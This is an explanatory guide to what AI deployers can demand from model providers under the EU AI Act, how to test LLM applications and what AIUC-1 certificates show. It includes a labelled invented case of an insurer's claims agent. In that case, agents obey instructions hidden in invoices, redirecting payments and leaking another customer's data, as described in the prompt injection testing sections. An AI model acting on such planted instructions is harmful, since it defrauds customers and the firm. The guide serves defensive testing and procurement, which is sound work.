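The AI Act distinguishes between deployers and downstream providers. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Article 3* defined a deployer as one that uses an AI system under its own authority for a non-personal purpose. A downstream provider integrates a model into an AI system and, under its own name, supplies that system or puts it into service for its own use.

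An insurer that buys a finished claims product is a deployer. If it builds the product on someone else's model, it is a downstream provider, and it also becomes a deployer once its staff use the system. According to European Commission guidance, AI agents are not a separate legal category, so the same distinction applies to them.

The right to documentation belongs to companies that build a model into a system. Article 53(1)(b), as it stood on the European Commission's *Article 53* page on 27 July 2026, requires model providers to inform companies that "intend to integrate" the model, so a builder can ask before it signs a contract. The information must give the builder a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable it to meet its own legal duties. Providers may still protect trade secrets, and most free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic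 risk.

The minimum contents listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII* include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, licence and information about its training data. The list doesn't mention red-team results, attack success rates or safeguards. Evaluation results go in separate documents, which the provider prepares for the authorities under Article 53(1)(a).

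A builder can still argue that it needs some results to understand the model's limitations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supports this argument. Providers that sign the code must publish contact details for such requests and supply, normally within 14 days, additional information that a builder needs for integration or legal compliance.

A request should therefore explain why the deployer needs the information. "Please send us your red-team reports" is easy to refuse. A better request is: "Our agent reads email from strangers. To integrate your model safely, we need to know how often it followed instructions planted in email during your tests, and which safeguards were on." A deployer that buys a finished product can ask its vendor to make the same request, because the legal right belongs to the vendor.

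Customers have stronger rights if the system is high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its legal provider. Since July 2026, the text has explicitly required the original provider to tell that company about known limitations and failure modes and to give it targeted technical access, including for testing. This is much closer to the request list than Annex XII is. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so a company should check for this before it starts building.

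Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the supplier of the model. Schnurr argues that suppliers may decline requests that aren't necessary for a specific legal duty, but that customers can ask for more when a component has a large influence on the system's risks. Apple and Microsoft, among others, supported the research series, and large technology companies would benefit from limits on such requests. The argument is still reasonable, since the law refers to "necessary" information.

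The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the amendments to Article 25. It also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the first of them now apply from December 2027. Anyone who needs this help sooner should put it in a contract.

### Terms to put in the contract

A deployer needs enough notice of model changes to repeat its own tests. If the tests take ten working days and the provider gives a week's notice, the deployer will have to either run an untested version or switch the product off. The notice requirement should also cover changes to safeguards and default settings. Urgent security fixes can be exempt if the provider tells the deployer about them the same day.

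The contract should also specify who retests what. It makes sense for the provider to rerun the tests whose results it gave the deployer, and for the deployer to rerun its own. If the new version does worse than an agreed limit, the deployer should be able to stay on the old one or end the contract without a penalty.

The deployer should agree with the provider on which incidents require notice and how quickly the provider must give it. Limiting notice to incidents that involve the deployer's own data is too narrow. If an attacker gets another customer's agent to leak files through a feature that both companies use, both need to know.

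A deployer should get the provider's written permission before its own red team starts testing, because the provider may mistake the tests for an attack and could ban the account. The permission should name the accounts, dates and kinds of attack, and give a contact who can tell the testers to stop. The deployer also needs permission from the companies that run its email or payment systems, unless it tests on copies of those systems.

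The least familiar contract term is a right to learn whether a faulty test setup affected past results. A column in SC Media recommends it for companies that buy tests from an outside evaluator. Most contracts require notice only when something goes wrong in the customer's own project. As the Irregular case showed, a fault found in one company's tests may also undermine another's.

SC Media suggests requiring notice only for serious faults in a configuration or shared service that the customer's tests used. The notice should identify the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed, any contact with outside networks, and the evidence still missing. The customer could also ask the evaluator to check old runs against the faulty setup, which works only if the evaluator has kept its logs.

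Many deployers have no contract with the evaluator and see its results only through the provider. They can adapt the term:

> If you learn of a serious fault in a test environment, harness or grader that produced a result you gave us, you will tell us within ten working days which results it affects. This applies even if you learn of it through work for someone else. At our request, you will check older results for the same fault.

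Deployers often buy a model through a cloud company or software vendor, which has to pass on the provider's notices. Schnurr favours this kind of chain for legally required information because a customer may not know all the companies further up. But if the provider, the cloud company and the vendor each take five working days to forward a notice, the deployer gets it three weeks late. The contract with the vendor should set a deadline for the whole chain.

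### What the deployer has to test itself

Even perfect answers from a provider can't cover the deployer's own documents, tools, instructions and users. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) points out that most testing concerns the safety of models, while connecting a model to existing data and systems creates more places for failure. The pilot matched 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms to gain practical experience with whole applications.

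Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) drew on this work for its free, voluntary guide, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). It covers five risks: false information, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts. The deployer first chooses the relevant risks and sets pass marks, then runs the tests, and finally analyses the results.

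The amount of testing depends on how severe and how likely a failure is. A failure is more severe if the application is open to the public or connected to other systems. It is more likely if the application acts without human approval, or if the model has been fine-tuned, which can weaken its safeguards. IMDA also counts the provider's own test results as evidence about likelihood, so good answers to the request list can help a deployer decide where to concentrate its tests.

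A deployer should set pass marks before testing begins, just as a provider should set its release thresholds in advance. For the most serious failures, IMDA recommends a hard gate, which is a limit the application must meet regardless of its other scores. For other failures, the deployer can compare the application with human staff, its previous version or the underlying model. The deployer may adjust a pass mark after testing, but only with documented evidence.

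Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. That may be sensible for a public chatbot whose occasional bad answers are embarrassing, but it would be far too low for an agent that can transfer money. Litmus treats high-stakes failures separately, and even one leads to an investigation.

IMDA recommends starting with at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad one. This is enough to reveal common problems, but rare ones need far more. The guide incorrectly states that roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. At that failure rate, the chance of seeing even one failure in 10,000 independent prompts is only 63%, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

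Tests should cover both the finished application and its parts. For example, an application can retrieve the wrong document and still give a correct answer, and a test of the answer alone would miss the fault.

Prompt injection deserves the most attention when an agent reads outside material. The tester gives the application an ordinary task that involves a document with planted instructions, and the application passes if it treats those instructions as information and carries on with the task. The test has to use the routes through which outsiders can get text into the deployer's system, and the provider can't know what those routes are.

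A case in the guide shows the value of such tailored tests. CheckMate is a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages on WhatsApp. The testing company Advai attacked it with samples from public test sets, including 300 from one and 100 from another, and with 386 prompts that people wrote specifically for it. The public sets gave a quick first impression, but Advai needed the tailored prompts to look for weaknesses specific to CheckMate, such as its handling of doctored content.

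IMDA advises deployers to repeat the tests after a significant change to the model, instructions or connected systems, and to run a smaller set of them at regular intervals. User complaints may reveal subjects the original tests left out.

The guide is mainly for applications that produce text, and IMDA acknowledges that agents need new methods. At a minimum, testers should check what an agent did as well as what it wrote, because an agent can write a polite, harmless reply and still make a wrong payment. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* also offers a governance framework for agents, updated in May 2026 with case studies. A key point of the framework is that people remain accountable for what their agents do.

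### What an AIUC-1 certificate establishes

A vendor may offer a certificate, such as one for AIUC-1, in place of detailed answers. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and wider effects on society. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a company that sells AI customer service agents, says that a certificate applies to a specific system or product and is valid for 12 months, with new tests at least every three months.

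The certificate is evidence that an outside auditor examined the product and found that it met the standard. This is stronger evidence than a vendor's own assurance, and the regular tests make it harder for a vendor to prepare only once a year.

A weakness of this process is that AIUC tests products it has helped to fix. Schellman, one of the auditing firms, says AIUC first helps the vendor close gaps, then runs the technical tests, which include prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. Schellman audits the evidence afterwards and says it does no consulting itself. AIUC has a reputation to protect, but its dual role is a good reason to ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

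Certification also can't show that the product is safe in the deployer's own setup. According to the page for BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, certification helps demonstrate that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". That claim is too broad, because an agent reliable enough to answer questions about opening hours may not be reliable enough to issue refunds. If a deployer connects a certified agent to its payment system, probably nobody has tested that combination.

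Before relying on a certificate, a deployer should check that the scope includes the features it plans to use. It should also ask for the date of the last test, the model version tested, and any failures that the auditor accepted. If the vendor switches models the day after a quarterly test, the new model could run for almost three months before the next test.

### An insurer's claims agent

Suppose an insurer wants an agent to handle small home and travel claims. The agent would read customers' emails and invoices, check their policies, write replies and pay claims of up to €2,000. The insurer builds the agent on a provider's model, which makes the insurer a downstream provider under EU law. Its lawyers check whether the agent counts as high-risk and whether the provider's terms allow this use. The company, the answers and the test results in this example are invented.

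The main threat is a fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice to redirect a payment or obtain another customer's documents. Before testing, the insurer sets two pass-or-fail conditions: no payment may go to an account that the customer hasn't confirmed, and no customer may receive another's data. It also decides that the agent must assess claims at least as well as the insurer's staff do.

The provider answers most of the insurer's questions:

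| Subject | Provider's answer | Consequence for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Same model, tested at a higher reasoning level | Tests must use the insurer's own level |
| Safeguards | A prompt injection filter, also active for API customers | The filter stays on, but needs testing with invoices |
| Known failures | Instructions in scanned images sometimes work | Tests must include scanned invoices |
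| Notice of changes | 30 days, with access to the old version | Enough time for a two-week retest |
| Attack results | 12 successes in 2,000 attempts on email tasks | Useful for email, but no evidence about payments |
| Outside report | The evaluator's summary only | Limited additional evidence |

The insurer then tests the agent with mock mailboxes and a payment system that moves no real money. Its testers prepare 300 claims containing hidden instructions. The agent sends money to the attacker's account in six cases and sends out another customer's data in three, so it fails both hard gates.

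Even a payment failure rate of 2% can lead to large losses, because a fraudster who finds an invoice that works can use it again. Fifty successful copies at €2,000 each would cost the insurer €100,000.

The insurer puts ordinary software between the agent and the payment system, rather than telling the agent more firmly to ignore instructions in invoices. A firmer instruction might help, but it would still leave the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to fool. The software pays only into accounts that customers confirmed before making a claim, and limits automatic payments to €500 each and €10,000 a day in total. The agent can now open only one customer's file at a time and reply only to the address in that file, and staff approve everything else.

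The testers prepare 300 new claims. The agent tries to redirect a payment in five of them, but the software blocks all five, and no data reaches the wrong person. The insurer records both the five attempts and the zero successes, because together they show that the model is still vulnerable and that the new controls compensate for it. The daily limit is still important, because 300 tests without a success can't rule out a rare one.

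One kind of fraud gets past these controls. A customer can hide an instruction to approve an inflated claim, and the money will go to the customer's own confirmed account. In 100 tests of this fraud, the agent overpays three times, and experienced staff assessing the same claims overpay five times. The agent therefore meets the third condition, although the sample is too small to show that it is better than staff. The insurer's staff also check a random 10% of automatic payments, so if someone submits 20 inflated claims, there is an 88% chance that staff will check at least one.

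The insurer decides to launch the agent for three months with the €500 limit. It will stop automatic payments at once if any money reaches an unconfirmed account, and will repeat the tests whenever the model, the filter or a connected system changes. Before raising the limit, it wants results from real claims and a larger test.

Without the provider's promise of 30 days' notice, the insurer would let the agent read claims and draft replies but would keep staff approval for every payment, since its test results could become outdated without anyone noticing. An AIUC-1 certificate for the provider's own products would not have changed the outcome, because the six wrong payments came from a combination of model and tools that only the insurer had built.

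### A shorter list for a small firm

A travel agency with ten employees can't negotiate special terms with a large AI company. It can still look for answers in public documents and choose a product for which they exist. Four questions are enough to start with:

- Does the system card cover the version we would use?
- Does it report prompt injection results with the number of attempts?
- Which limitations does the provider admit?
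- Can we stay on one version, or at least get an email when it changes?

If the agency builds its own tool on a model, it has rights under Article 53 whatever its size, and it can write to the contact address that signatories of the EU code must publish. If it buys a finished product, it can send the four questions to the vendor. A trade association could ask on behalf of many such firms and would be harder to ignore.

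Testing doesn't have to be expensive either. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to run some of IMDA's tests in Moonshot, a free tool. The user connects the application, selects a test, such as one for data disclosure, and chooses the number of prompts. Moonshot then gives a grade from A to E and a downloadable report. A good grade from a test with only a few prompts means little. The agency should also write 30 prompts based on its own customers' emails, including a few with planted instructions.

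A firm that can't afford thorough tests should give its agent less power. The agency could let the agent draft replies but have an employee send them, keep it away from payments, and limit its access to the current booking. An attacker who fools the agent would then also have to fool the employee. If the vendor won't announce model changes, the agency can rerun its 30 prompts on the first Monday of every month and compare the answers with the previous ones.
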